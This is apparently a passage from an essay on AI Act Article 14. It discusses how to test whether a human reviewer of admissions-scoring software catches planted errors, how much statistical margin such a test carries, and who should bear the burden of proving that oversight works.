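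1. Before the season, the university decides which kinds of fault matter and what result would be good enough. It writes both down.
2. Staff copy old applications, change the identifying details, and give them faulty scores. Some have a grade entered wrongly, and some come from schools without grades.
3. The university tells the reviewer that it will test her during the season but not when. It mixes the false applications into her normal work at different times of day.
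4. Staff follow each correction to the committee's list, then remove the false applications before the committee meets.
5. They also count how many sound scores she changed, and a second person rechecks those changes in case the reviewer found a real fault.
6. Afterwards, someone goes through the missed errors with her, privately.

The fifth step is necessary because a reviewer who rejects every score would catch all 246 errors. Only invented applicants get the faulty scores, so real applicants are never at risk.

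The main choice is what share of applications should contain planted errors. If one in ten does, the reviewer needs to see only 2,460 applications, which takes 82 hours. But people notice more errors when errors are common, so she may do better in the test than in an ordinary week. Planting errors in one in fifty makes the test more realistic but requires 12,300 applications.

If the university requires a true rate of at least 80%, a result of exactly 80% isn't enough, because the true rate could be 75%. She would have to catch about 85% of the 246 errors for the whole margin of error to lie above 80%. If ten reviewers share the 246 errors, their average can meet the requirement even if one of them is weak. Each sees only about 25 errors, so the margin for any one reviewer is roughly 16 points.

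### What the test measures

A test like this covers some of the four conditions much better than others:

| Condition | What the test can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Whether she recognises the planted kinds of fault | Faults nobody thought to plant, and unfairness visible only across many files |
| Causal power | Whether her corrections reach the committee's list | Whether she could get the software suspended or repaired |
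| Self-control | Whether she catches fewer errors late in the day | Whether she would give way under pressure from the dean |
| Fitting intentions | Whether she treats similar applicants differently | What she does when she is sure that nobody is checking |

The university could test for prejudice by planting the same errors in pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent nationality. With 123 errors in each group, the difference between the two detection rates would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test would detect a reviewer who ignores most errors that disadvantage foreigners, but not one who is slightly less careful with foreigners' applications.

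The result also goes out of date quickly, because it applies only to the reviewer, software version and workload tested. Langer and colleagues ask how often to repeat such tests, for example after an update or a change of staff, but there is no settled answer. Results from one setting may also be a poor guide to performance in another. A reviewer who is good at finding wrongly entered grades has not shown that she could supervise a driverless car, or even spot unfair scores in hiring.

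### Who should have to prove that oversight works?

Article 14 requires oversight but leaves proof that it works for later. Ben Green, whose survey of policies found little evidence that people can do what those policies require, would reverse the order. Under his proposal, a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Green calls this institutional oversight because it puts the burden on the organisation rather than the individual overseer.

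The proposal fits the logic of the AI Act better than the Act's own procedure does. If oversight is the reason for accepting a system's remaining risks, it seems odd to put the system into use before anyone knows whether the oversight reduces them. Other safety measures, such as fire doors, are not accepted without evidence that they work, and a manufacturer's instruction to staff to be aware of the danger would not count as evidence.

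The strongest objection is the burden on small organizations. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about compliance weighs most on small businesses, which can't afford a department to deal with it, and may keep them from using AI at all. The planted-error test shows how serious the burden could be. A college with 600 applicants a year that plants one error for every 50 real applications can plant only 12 a year, so it would need about twenty years to reach 246.

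Small organisations should not be held to a lower standard of oversight just because they are small. Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the risk, and a wrongful rejection harms an applicant as much at a small college as at a large university.

Sharing the work would be better. Twenty-one such colleges using the same software could together gather 252 planted errors in one season, if their reviewers had similar training and workloads. The software company could also run the larger experiment once for all its customers, to test whether trained people can detect faults using its screens. An outside body should check the results, because the company would be testing its own product, with reviewers who are probably less tired than real admissions staff in February.

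Each college would then have to test only what differs locally, such as how long its reviewer has for each file and whether her corrections reach the committee. This testing takes days rather than years and follows the Act's division between provider and deployer. A college that can't do it could still use the software for jobs where a mistake does little damage, such as reminding applicants about missing documents.
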